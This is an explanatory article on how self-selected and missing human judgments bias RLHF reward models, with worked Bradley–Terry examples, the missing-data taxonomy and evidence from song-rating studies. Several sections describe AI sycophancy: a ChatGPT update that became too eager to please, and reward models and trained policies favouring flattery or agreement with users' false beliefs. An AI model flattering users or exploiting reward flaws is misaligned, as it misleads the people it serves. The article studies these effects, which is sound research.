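# Self-selected annotation and bias in reward models

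## How judgments reach a reward model, and how they go missing

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives an AI system's response a numerical score. Developers train it on human judgments of which response is better, then use its scores to adjust a large language model, the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The annotators, the people whose judgments enter the training data, include both paid workers and ordinary users of the product.

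Annotators rarely judge everything they could. They decide whether to take part, what to ask about and which comparisons to skip, and the platform also affects which judgments are collected. The reward model learns only from the collected judgments, so the missing ones matter if they would have differed from the rest.

### From judgments to a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes how judgments usually reach a reward model. Developers take a language model already trained on a vast body of text and fine-tune it on good example answers. They then collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two candidate responses and records a judgment by choosing the better one. Choosing is easier than writing a perfect answer, and it suits qualities such as tone or politeness, which have no single correct answer.

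*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how workers compared responses in an early Anthropic project. A worker typed a request, read two responses and picked the more helpful and honest one. The conversation then continued from the chosen response, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

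To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The log-odds of preferring one response over another equal the difference between their rewards. A difference of 0 means an even split, a difference of 1 means that 73% of judgments favour the response with the higher reward, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding the same number to every response's reward changes none of these probabilities, so judgments can determine only the differences between rewards.

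Training picks the reward function that makes the recorded judgments most probable. With $n$ judgments, and with $y_w$ for the response the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the one they rejected, it maximises the average log-likelihood

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

Only the judgments that arrive contribute terms, one each. The function $r$ is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta built the reward models for its character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger this way, starting from a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1.

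In the last stage the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Left unchecked, this process tends to find responses that score well only because of flaws in the reward model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and look for the policy $\pi$ (the language model, viewed as a distribution over responses) that maximises

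$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and $\tau$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty limits the effect of an error in the reward but does not correct the error. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, so an error of $\delta$ in the reward difference between two responses multiplies the odds of producing one over the other by $e^{\delta/\tau}$. For example, if $\tau = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the error moves a predicted even split only to 55–45, but it multiplies the best policy's odds of producing the over-scored response over the other by about 7.4.

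Feedback that users volunteer can also become a reward signal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to ChatGPT that added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days after release because the model had become too eager to please. The company believed that the added signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal.

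### Where a judgment can drop out

The possible judgments form a huge grid, with a row for every person whose preferences matter and a column for every comparison they could judge. Nearly every cell is empty. A judgment can go missing at five points before it fills a cell.

**Who joins.** Bai and colleagues recruited US-based workers with a "master" qualification on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of them had produced about 80% of the data when the researchers reviewed it, and the researchers kept on those whose conversations were the most sophisticated and varied. OpenAI screened labelers for its InstructGPT models more directly, hiring them partly on how well they agreed with the researchers, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Consumer products can allow partial participation. Under OpenAI's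 *How your data is used to improve model performance*, people who opt out of training can still send ratings, so they may enter the data only through conversations they chose to rate.

**Annotators can choose what to ask about or which task to do.** For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 people in many countries to talk with language models on topics they chose. Older participants brought up elections and travel more than younger ones, and US participants asked about abortion more than people from any other region. Some of the Anthropic workers had the job of provoking harmful responses, and the researchers frequently invited them to switch to ordinary helpful conversations, so the judgments about harm came from people willing to stay.

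Some judgments go missing because annotators or users skip the comparison. *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023) told annotators who did not know a topic to do some light research or skip the task. A Harry Potter prompt would then collect judgments mainly from people who know the books or are willing to look them up. Users have even less reason to answer. In the OpenAI forum thread *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, one user reports deleting the chat whenever ChatGPT asks which of two responses is better. That is a single anecdote, but low response is common. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) found thumbs ratings on only 0.6% of turns with a coding assistant inside Google.

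On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing language models, visitors write the prompt, but the site draws the two anonymous models that answer. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that the site also changes the sampling weights as it adds and retires models. A visitor may therefore have a firm view on some pair of models and never get to express it.

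Some judgments are filtered out after they are collected. The Anthropic interface let workers say how strongly they preferred a response, and the researchers dropped every comparison marked with the weakest preference. Teams can also discard whole batches. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert writes that teams buying judgments from a vendor should expect to discard more of the early batches than of the later ones.

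A skipped or filtered comparison can leave a log entry with the prompt, the responses and the annotator's identifier, so an analyst can at least count the missing judgments. There is no such entry for people who never signed up to annotate or for prompts that nobody typed.

Missing judgments do not always do harm. Arena voters can declare both responses bad, and 17.1% of the votes that Chen and colleagues studied did so. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to winners and losers can't use these votes. Dropping them leaves the stronger model's share of the other votes unchanged only if the dropped comparisons have the same ordering as those that remain, as Chen and colleagues point out.

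### Three kinds of missing judgment

Statisticians have a standard vocabulary for that condition, which goes back to Donald Rubin and Roderick Little. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) applies it to song ratings. For preference data, let $S = 1$ if the judgment in a given cell of the grid is observed and $S = 0$ if it is missing. Let $L$ be the judgment's content, with $L = 1$ if the annotator prefers the first response. When $S = 0$, $L$ is the choice the annotator would have made. Let $X$ stand for everything on record, including the prompt, the two responses, the annotator's profile and the judgments that did arrive.

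Judgments are *missing completely at random* (MCAR) when neither their content nor anything on record affects whether they go missing:

$$P(S=1 \mid L, X) = P(S=1).$$

If a storage fault wipes out a random tenth of all judgments, the data set shrinks and the estimates become noisier but not biased.

Judgments are *missing at random* (MAR), a confusing name for a weaker condition, when only recorded information affects whether they go missing:

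$$P(S=1 \mid L, X) = P(S=1 \mid X).$$

Suppose a platform sends half of its coding prompts but only a tenth of its recipe prompts to annotators, who answer everything they receive. Coding is over-represented, but within each category the judged comparisons resemble the unjudged ones. *Labels or Preferences?* (2026) assumes this kind of design for human judgments of AI outputs, where the selection of items for labelling depends on recorded features.

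Judgments are *missing not at random* (MNAR) when $S$ still depends on $L$, or on unrecorded causes of $L$, after accounting for everything in $X$. In the conversations used in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), positive feedback made up only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied users often just left. Here $L$ is a verdict on one response rather than a choice between two, but the user's opinion still affects whether it is recorded.

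MAR matters because it lets an analyst ignore the process that removed the judgments. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the reward model and $\mu$ those of the missingness process. An observed judgment contributes $P(S=1 \mid L, X; \mu)\,P(L \mid X; \theta)$ to the likelihood. For a missing one, the analyst has to sum over the answers it might have held:

$$\sum_{l} P(S=0 \mid L=l, X; \mu)\,P(L=l \mid X; \theta).$$

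Under MAR, the first factor does not depend on $l$, so it moves outside the sum, and the remaining terms add up to 1. The missing cell then carries no information about $\theta$, and maximising the ordinary Bradley–Terry likelihood is valid, provided $\theta$ and $\mu$ are separate parameters. Under MNAR, the sum does not simplify, and a fit that omits it maximises the wrong likelihood.

The standard likelihood for reward models pools everyone's judgments and, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, drops the annotator's identity. Suppose older people answer travel prompts more often and also prefer different answers to them. If the platform records age, the judgments can be MAR given the full record. But the reward model takes only the prompt and the responses as input, and given those alone, $S$ and $L$ are correlated through age, so recording age helps only if the analysis uses it. Marlin and colleagues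 make the general point that MAR can hold for the true model of the data and fail for a simpler one.

### Bias needs a target

Bias is the gap between the value an estimate approaches with unlimited data and the quantity it is meant to estimate. For a reward model, the target quantity is far from obvious. Liu and colleagues list an average utility, a utility for some subgroup, a personalised utility and a robust aggregate as candidates, and treat the choice as the central statistical problem raised by annotator disagreement. Calling a set of judgments biased has no definite meaning until someone chooses the target.

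Part of choosing the target is deciding whose preferences count. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) defines the target as the average of $p_h(x)$ over a stated population, where $p_h(x)$ is the probability that person $h$ prefers the second response in comparison $x$. A simple tally of judgments estimates this average without bias when the annotators are independent random draws from that population. Reward modelling commonly assumes that they are, according to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025). Twenty prolific Mechanical Turk workers are hardly a random draw from a chatbot's users, although their judgments could be flawless if the target were what those twenty workers prefer.

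Kirk and colleagues showed how much the population matters by letting samples of 100 people choose a language model and then measuring how well it suited various groups. For the US population as a whole, all-white samples appeared to do better than representative ones, but non-white people ended up worse off. The target population also doesn't have to mirror the user base. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue for deliberately including a range of perspectives, partly because marginalised groups can spot errors that others miss.

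Defining the target also means choosing which comparisons it covers. In the PRISM data, the model zephyr-7b ranked high in conversations about controversial subjects but not in unguided ones, and claude-2 showed the reverse pattern, so a ranking depends on the mix of prompts. Developers sometimes set that mix on purpose. Nie and colleagues required at least 10% of their training samples to be first turns of a conversation and capped any one character at 3%, however popular. These rules made the sample less representative of actual traffic, but they may have made it a better match for the product Meta wanted.

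Bias also depends on whether the target counts each person equally or in proportion to how strongly they feel. This choice can reverse which response ranks higher, even when no judgment is missing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two thirds of people have a reward difference of 1.5 in favour of response A, and the remaining third have a difference of 5 in favour of B. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the first group chooses A 82% of the time and the second less than 1% of the time, so A wins about 55% of all judgments. A single reward model fitted to the pooled data puts A ahead by 0.19, whereas the average of people's own reward differences puts B ahead by 0.67. The fit is unbiased if the target is the average choice probability, but if the target is the average reward, it is off by 0.86 and favours the wrong response.

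Strength of feeling has to be measured separately, because more comparisons would not be enough to determine it. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) reports that when annotators differ, no RLHF algorithm can recover the population's mean reward for every possible population, even from infinitely many comparisons. PRISM recorded scores from 1 to 100 with a slider, but these are harder to compare between people. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time annotators take to choose, assuming a model of decision-making in which stronger preferences tend to produce faster choices.

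## What each kind of selection does to the learned reward

How missing judgments distort a reward depends on what drives them. Take one comparison $c$, a prompt with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$. As before, $S=1$ if the judgment arrives and $L=1$ if the annotator prefers $y_1$. Call $L$ the verdict, whether or not anyone records it. Bayes' rule gives the odds among the judgments that do arrive:

$$\frac{P(L=1\mid S=1,c)}{P(L=0\mid S=1,c)}=\frac{P(L=1\mid c)}{P(L=0\mid c)}\times\frac{P(S=1\mid L=1,c)}{P(S=1\mid L=0,c)}.$$

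The last factor is the selection ratio. It equals 2 if people who prefer $y_1$ are twice as likely to submit a judgment as people who prefer $y_2$. Kundu, Morrison and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Understanding Selection Bias in Real-World Healthcare Data*, use the same identity for hospital databases, where people with a disease can be more likely to be on file. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Since the Bradley–Terry model equates log-odds with a reward difference, the learned difference includes the log of the selection ratio. A ratio of 2 adds 0.69, and collecting more judgments in the same way does not remove this bias.

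### Selection on the text of the comparison

Suppose annotators skip long responses and prompts about tax law, but the people who answer any given comparison are representative of the target population, and which response they prefer doesn't affect whether they answer. The selection ratio is then 1. The labels on each comparison reflect the population's split of opinion, and the skipping changes only how often each comparison appears in the data.

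Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what those frequencies do. Write $p(c)$ for the true probability that $y_1$ wins and $\hat p_r(c)$ for the probability that a reward function $r$ implies. Up to constants, the Bradley–Terry training loss equals

$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(c)\,\|\,\hat p_r(c)\big)\big],$$

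where the average runs over comparisons as often as they occur in the data. If some reward function matches $p(c)$ everywhere, it sets every term to zero. No choice of weights can improve on zero, so the fit recovers the true preferences whichever comparisons people like to answer. Selection then costs only precision, with one exception. If nobody ever judges a poem against an essay, directly or through a chain of other comparisons, the data leave the gap between poems and essays open. A neural network will still output a number for it, based on whatever it learned elsewhere.

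A model is misspecified when no reward function matches all the choice probabilities. Fitting it then lowers accuracy on rare comparisons to raise it on common ones. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that, under misspecification, the best Bradley–Terry reward always depends on the distribution of responses in the comparisons.

Pooling people who disagree is enough to cause this. Each person may follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but the average of their choice probabilities generally doesn't follow it for any single reward. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a Bradley–Terry fit to pooled judgments ranks responses by their Borda count. This is an old voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. Their proof assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up for judgment.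 A more general version appears in a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, in which the two responses in a comparison are independent draws from some distribution $D$:

$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big].$$

The argument is short. At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ is zero, which forces

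$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\big].$$

The right-hand side increases with $r(y)$, so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward. But the score also depends on $D$, and selection on text changes $D$.

Selection that depends only on which responses are being compared can reverse a ranking, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C in that order, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and everyone judges pairs by their own ranking. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and B beats C unanimously. If people judge all three pairs equally often, B wins 70% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%, so the fitted reward puts B ahead of A by 0.31, even though most annotators prefer A to B. Now suppose C is very long, and annotators answer comparisons containing it only a fifth as often, regardless of their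 traits or verdicts. The fit then puts A ahead of B by 0.23. The order switches once each comparison with C is answered less than half as often as the A–B comparison.

Both results are correct Borda rankings for different mixes of comparisons, and choosing between them is part of defining the target. The second result isn't better just because it agrees with the majority on A against B. Halpern and colleagues note that Borda's rule favours responses that nearly everyone finds acceptable over ones that a narrow majority likes and the rest dislike. How well a response does by that standard depends on which other responses it is compared with.

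Real preference data depart from the Bradley–Terry model. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that a single reward can reproduce a set of log-odds exactly only if they sum to zero around every cycle, such as A against B, B against C and C against A. Votes from Chatbot Arena violate this condition by more than sampling noise would explain. Xing attributes the violation to people paying more attention to some comparisons than others, but pooled disagreement can also cause it, as it does for A, B and C above.

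A model can also be misspecified because the reward function is too simple. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem that, for some populations, a reward that is linear in a fixed set of text features will rank two responses in the wrong order after fitting, even though every annotator prefers the same one. The same few parameters have to fit all the comparisons, so common kinds of comparison can outweigh a unanimous preference on a rare kind. The linear case is a simplification, since developers usually train the features along with the final layer, but it shows why a large reward model isn't automatically safe from selection on text.

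### Selection on who the annotator is

Now let people differ in how readily they volunteer, and let that go along with what they prefer. Person $h$ submits a judgment with probability $s_h$, the propensity, and prefers response A with probability $p_h$. For any one person, the verdict still has no effect on whether they submit it. The share of submitted judgments that favour A is $\mathbb{E}[s_h p_h]/\mathbb{E}[s_h]$, so

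$$\text{observed share}-\text{true share}=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s_h,p_h)}{\mathbb{E}[s_h]}.$$

Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Members of the first prefer A with probability 0.9 and volunteer with probability 0.4. Members of the second prefer A with probability 0.3 and volunteer with probability 0.1. The true share for A is 0.60, but four fifths of the volunteers come from the first group, so the observed share is $0.8\times0.9+0.2\times0.3=0.78$. If the reward gap is the log-odds of the share, it appears to be 1.27 instead of 0.41.

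That error exaggerates A's real lead. If the volunteering rates stay the same but the groups prefer A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.2, the error reverses the ranking. The true share preferring A is 0.40, so B should rank higher, but the volunteers favour A by 52 to 48.

Only the ratio between the two groups' volunteering rates matters here. If 4% and 1% of the groups volunteered instead of 40% and 10%, the observed shares would be the same, so the size of the bias can't be judged from the response rate alone.

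The volunteers in each group represent it correctly, so if the platform records group membership, an analyst can reweight the groups to their true sizes.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a hypothetical chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US aid for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grants less, which seriously harms the students who need them. The customers are unrepresentative, but even a perfectly representative sample of students might not fix the problem, because low-income students could still be a minority and the judgments don't record how strongly they feel.

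When people write their own prompts, the mix of annotators changes from one prompt to the next. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, give the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions than other users and also prefer more technical answers. The reward for specialised prompts is then learned mostly from experts' preferences. They treat this as a failure of unconfoundedness, the assumption that people's preferences are unrelated to which texts they judge. Whether it biases the reward depends on the target. If the target is what satisfies the people who typically ask a question, experts are the right judges of expert questions. Problems arise when a layperson asks one, or when the reward model learns from those prompts to favour jargon in general.

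Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) suggest in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that someone who writes a prompt built on a false belief probably holds that belief and may well prefer the response that agrees with it. A sycophantic reward model favors responses that endorse users' mistaken views. They conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when people judge responses to their own prompts than when others judge them.

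Suppose 10% of people hold a misconception and choose the response that agrees with it 80% of the time, while everyone else chooses that response 20% of the time. Randomly assigned annotators would favour the agreeing response in 26% of judgments. If only people who hold the misconception write prompts that express it, and they judge the answers themselves, the figure would be 80%. Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. A direct test would collect judgments on the same comparisons from both the people who wrote the prompts and independent annotators.

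### Selection on the verdict

In the cases so far, a person's verdict has not affected whether that person submits it, but it may. People may be more willing to click when the better response pleased them or told them something they wanted to hear. The selection ratio then reflects the verdict's direct effect on submission, and the effect on the reward depends on how the ratio varies between comparisons.

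Selection is easiest to handle when the ratio of submission rates between the two outcomes is constant. *Multi-Source Causal Inference Using Control Variates* (2021) proves that when selection depends only on a yes-or-no outcome, a logistic model keeps its slope and only its intercept shifts, by the log of the ratio. Epidemiologists rely on this in case-control studies, which deliberately recruit far more sick people than a random sample would contain. In preference data, the equivalent is a ratio that depends on screen position. Suppose people submit twice as often when the left-hand response wins. An intercept for the left-hand position absorbs the effect completely. Even without an intercept, the effect cancels if the platform shows every pair equally often in each order, because each response then gets the doubled rate on half of its wins and the ratio of wins to losses stays the same.

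It's different if the ratio follows the content of the winning response. Let $f(y)$ be some feature of a response, for example $f=1$ if it flatters the user and $f=0$ if it doesn't. Suppose that people submit with probability proportional to $e^{k f(\text{winner})}$, where $k$ sets the strength of the effect. The selection ratio is $e^{k f(y_1)}/e^{k f(y_2)}$, so the observed log-odds are

$$r(y_1)-r(y_2)+k f(y_1)-k f(y_2)=\big[r+kf\big](y_1)-\big[r+kf\big](y_2).$$

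This is exactly a Bradley–Terry model with reward $r+kf$. With $k=0.5$, people are about 1.65 times as likely to submit when the winner is flattering. If 10% of people submit when the plain response wins, 16.5% submit when the flattering one does. A true 50–50 split then appears in the data as 62–38 in favor of flattery, and the learned reward gives flattery a bonus of 0.5 that doesn't reflect anyone's preferences.

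No test of fit on the collected judgments can reveal the bonus, because the bonus causes no misfit. If the log-odds summed to zero around every cycle before selection, they still do afterward. Accuracy on held-out judgments will also look fine, since those judgments were selected in the same way.

A log of skipped comparisons is not enough to show whether the learned reward is right either. It would show that comparisons with a flattering response attract more answers. But suppose a different population truly has the reward $r+kf$, and only the text of a comparison affects whether people answer. With suitable response rates, that population would produce exactly the same log and judgments, and the learned reward would be right for it but wrong for the first population. Distinguishing the two requires judgments collected some other way or an assumption about the size of the selection ratio.

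Xing derives the same formula from a model in which everyone answers, but annotators have a default liking for certain surface qualities, such as a familiar format or a concise style, which they would discount on reflection. If each response has its own default appeal $b$, the choices fit a Bradley–Terry model with reward $\beta R+b$, where $R$ is the reward people would endorse after careful thought and $\beta$ is how attentive they are. Xing also shows that comparison data alone cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. So if a reward model favours confident, tidy answers, we can't tell from its training data whether people submitted judgments selectively, judged carelessly or really like such answers.

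### Selection on strength of feeling

People often don't bother to answer when two responses seem about equally good. To model this, let $d$ be the true reward gap between A and B, and let an annotator feel a difference of $d$ plus random noise with a logistic distribution. If everyone answered and chose A whenever the felt difference was positive, the result would be the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. Instead, let people answer only when the felt difference is larger than $t$ in either direction. The chance of a submitted judgment for A is $\sigma(d-t)$, the chance of one for B is $\sigma(-d-t)$, and the learned gap is

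$$\log\frac{\sigma(d-t)}{\sigma(-d-t)}=\log\frac{1+e^{t+d}}{1+e^{t-d}}.$$

In a worked example with $t=2$, a true gap of 0.5 becomes a learned gap of about 0.88. Only 26% of people answer, and 71% of them choose A, compared with the 62% who would choose A if everyone answered. Small gaps grow by a factor of $2\sigma(t)$, about 1.76 here. Large gaps grow by a smaller factor, so a gap of 3 becomes 4.7. As long as everyone has the same underlying reward, this never changes which response has the higher learned reward.

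The threshold model goes back to the statisticians Rao and Kupper, who proposed in 1967 that judges declare a tie when they perceive too small a difference. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) use it to train language models on tied comparisons, setting the threshold so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At that threshold, discarding the ties would enlarge small gaps in the learned reward by a factor of 1.5.

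They also use Davidson's rival model, in which the ratio of wins to losses doesn't depend on the number of ties. If that model is right, discarding ties doesn't distort the estimated gaps. So the effect of missing weak judgments depends on why people call something a tie, which developers rarely know.

Forcing people to choose has the opposite effect if they break ties at random. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024) show in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* that these random choices shrink the learned gap. With the same threshold of 2, a true gap of 0.5 would be learned as 0.21 under forced choice, compared with 0.88 when undecided people abstain.

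Researchers sometimes impose a threshold themselves because close judgments can be unreliable. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own judgments three days later and favoured the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The "slightly better" judgments were especially inconsistent, so the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that adding near-ties to ordinary training made translations and summaries worse. In their translation tests, though, an automatic quality score both identified the ties and graded the results, so the tests did not capture the conflicting tastes among annotators that turn a stretched gap into a wrong ranking.

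For example, suppose 85% of people have a gap of 0.5 in favour of A and 15% have a gap of 3 in favour of B. If everyone answers, A gets 53.6% of the judgments. With a threshold of 2, 26% of the majority and 74% of the minority answer. The minority then supplies a third of all judgments, and A's share drops to 47.3%, so B ranks higher.

If the target counts every judgment equally, selection has reversed the correct ranking. But if the target weights judgments by how much people care, selection has corrected the ranking, because the mean gap in this population is $0.85\times0.5-0.15\times3=-0.025$, slightly in favour of B.

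Silence is an unreliable measure of intensity, however. If only the size of the minority changes, B overtakes A on the mean gap when the minority reaches 14.3% of the population. B overtakes A at 12.8% in the submitted judgments, and at 21.3% if everybody answers. The submitted judgments happen to come close to the mean here, but with a minority of 14% they favor B when A is still ahead on the mean gap. A different threshold would move the crossing point, and nobody chose the threshold with welfare in mind.

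It is also debatable whether stronger feelings should count for more. Siththaranjan and colleagues criticise pooled comparisons for giving low-income students too little weight in the Pell Grant example, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Letting people opt out when they feel little gives stronger feelings more weight, even if nobody decided that it should.

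### What reaches the trained model

An error in the learned reward matters only if it changes what the language model writes. The best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. This formula makes some of the errors above harmless and greatly amplifies others.

An error $g(x)$ that is the same for every response to a prompt $x$ does not change the ideal policy. Adding it to the reward multiplies the weight of each response by $e^{g(x)/\tau}$, and this factor cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proves this. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt cannot create such an error, but thumbs ratings can, for instance if people are in a better mood when they ask for recipes than when they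 ask about taxes.

A uniform stretch of the reward is nearly as harmless. Multiplying every gap by 1.76 has the same effect as dividing $\tau$ by 1.76, so a penalty of 0.1 acts like one of 0.057. The model moves further from its starting point than the developers intended, but they can undo that by raising $\tau$. Raising $\tau$ only approximately corrects the stretch that silence produces, because that stretch is weaker for large gaps and may be stronger on some topics than others.

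Nothing comparably simple cancels the bonus $kf$ in a reward of $r+kf$. Like any error in a reward difference, it has an exponential effect in training, multiplying the odds of a response with $f=1$ over one with $f=0$ by $e^{k/\tau}$. Suppose people are 1.65 times as likely to submit a judgment when the flattering response wins, which corresponds to $k=0.5$. With $\tau=0.1$, training raises that ratio to the tenth power and so multiplies the odds by $e^5$, or about 148.

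The effect depends heavily on the size of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues use 0.1 by default but 0.5 for summarising text, and at 0.5 the same selection multiplies the odds by only 2.7. Suppose a correctly trained model would write flattering responses 1% of the time, and that the true reward is otherwise unrelated to flattery. The biased reward raises this to 60% at a penalty of 0.1 and to 2.7% at a penalty of 0.5.

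Errors from selection on a trait can grow in the same way. In the example where volunteers flipped the ranking, the correct reward gap was $-0.41$ and the learned one was $0.08$. If the starting model is equally likely to produce A and B, and $\tau=0.1$, training on the correct reward would make it choose A over B 1.7% of the time. Training on the reward learned from the volunteers' judgments makes it choose A 69% of the time.

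For features in general, Shapira and colleagues give an exact expression. Let $g(x,y)$ measure some behaviour, such as agreeing with a false claim. Training changes its average on a prompt by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\,e^{r/\tau}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big[e^{r/\tau}\big]}.$$

The behaviour becomes more common if it correlates with high reward among the starting model's own responses. The same identity applies with the correctly trained policy in place of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the error $kf$ in place of $r$. The covariance is then between $f$ and $e^{kf/\tau}$. If $k$ is positive, $e^{kf/\tau}$ rises with $f$, so the covariance cannot be negative. Selection in favour of a feature therefore never makes that feature rarer than correct training would. It has no effect on a prompt where the model's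 responses all have the feature or all lack it.

They also checked whether errors in real reward models have the predicted effect. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. They then used best-of-$N$ sampling, in which the language model generates $N$ responses and the one with the highest reward is selected. As $N$ grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing responses had scored higher and less common on the others. The experiment confirms that bias in the reward affects behaviour. It doesn't identify the source of the bias, which could also have come from annotators who all answered but liked being agreed with.

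Unlike the penalty formula, best-of-$N$ sampling also limits the damage, because it can multiply the probability of any response by at most $N$, however wrong the reward is. If 1% of the starting model's responses are flattering, the best of 16 will be flattering at most 15% of the time, because in the other 85% of cases none of the 16 is flattering.

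## What research on missing ratings found

The selection ratios in the examples so far were invented. To measure a real one, a researcher needs both the opinions people volunteered and the opinions the same people gave about items picked at random. Such data exist for songs. People who build recommender systems, the software that suggests songs or films from users' ratings, faced the problem of missing opinions well before anyone trained a reward model.

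### Chosen songs and random songs

LaunchCast was Yahoo's internet radio service. Each listener had a personal station and could rate the current song from one to five stars, which could influence the songs played later. Between 22 August and 12 September 2006, 35,786 US listeners clicked a link in the player and joined a study by Marlin and colleagues. Most of the results concern 5,400 of them who had already rated at least ten of the study's songs.

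The study began with a questionnaire. About 65% of the listeners said their opinion of a song affects whether they rate it. When asked how often they rate songs, 94% answered "very often" for songs they love and 78% for songs they hate, but only 37% did for songs they feel neutral about.

Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2011), in *Recommender Systems*, explain the dip in the middle by what listeners gained from rating. Rating was the only control listeners had over the music, so they had good reason to rate songs they hated or loved, but no reason to rate songs they felt neutral about. Marlin and colleagues expect some such bias wherever users choose what to rate, but they expect its shape to depend on what users gain by rating.

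Next, each listener heard 30-second clips of about ten songs drawn at random from a pool of 1,000 and rated all of them. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer among these ratings than among the ones people had volunteered. Archimbaud, Alfons and Wilms (2024), in *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, looked at the 2,361 listeners who had volunteered at least 20 ratings. One star was the most common rating these listeners volunteered, followed by five stars. Among their ratings of the randomly drawn songs, one star was also the most common, and each higher rating was rarer than the one below it.

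The gap between volunteered and random ratings also appears within individual songs, so people choosing better songs to rate can't fully explain it. For half of the songs, the two sets of ratings differed by at least 0.875 bits on a symmetrised version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Being in a study also doesn't seem to have changed how people answered. In about 1,700 cases the same person had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed well.

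This still doesn't prove that the ratings are missing not at random, because a model with enough information about each listener might explain the whole gap. Marlin and colleagues therefore rely on the questionnaire as well as the ratings when they call the evidence against the missing-at-random (MAR) assumption compelling.

The songs were chosen at random, but listeners took part only if they noticed a link and clicked it. They also needed to have rated songs before, and Lyu, Dai and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Semi-Synthetic Dataset Generation Framework for Causal Inference in Recommender Systems* that this requirement could leave selection bias even in the ratings of random songs. Listeners who never rate anything are absent from both sets of ratings.

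### One coin for each star

Marlin and colleagues then built a model of the ratings that includes the choice to rate. The first part of the model sorts listeners into hidden groups with similar tastes. A listener belongs to group $k$ with probability $\theta_k$, and members of group $k$ give song $d$ a rating of $v$ stars with probability $\beta_{vdk}$. This part is a mixture model, and on its own it treats missing ratings as missing at random.

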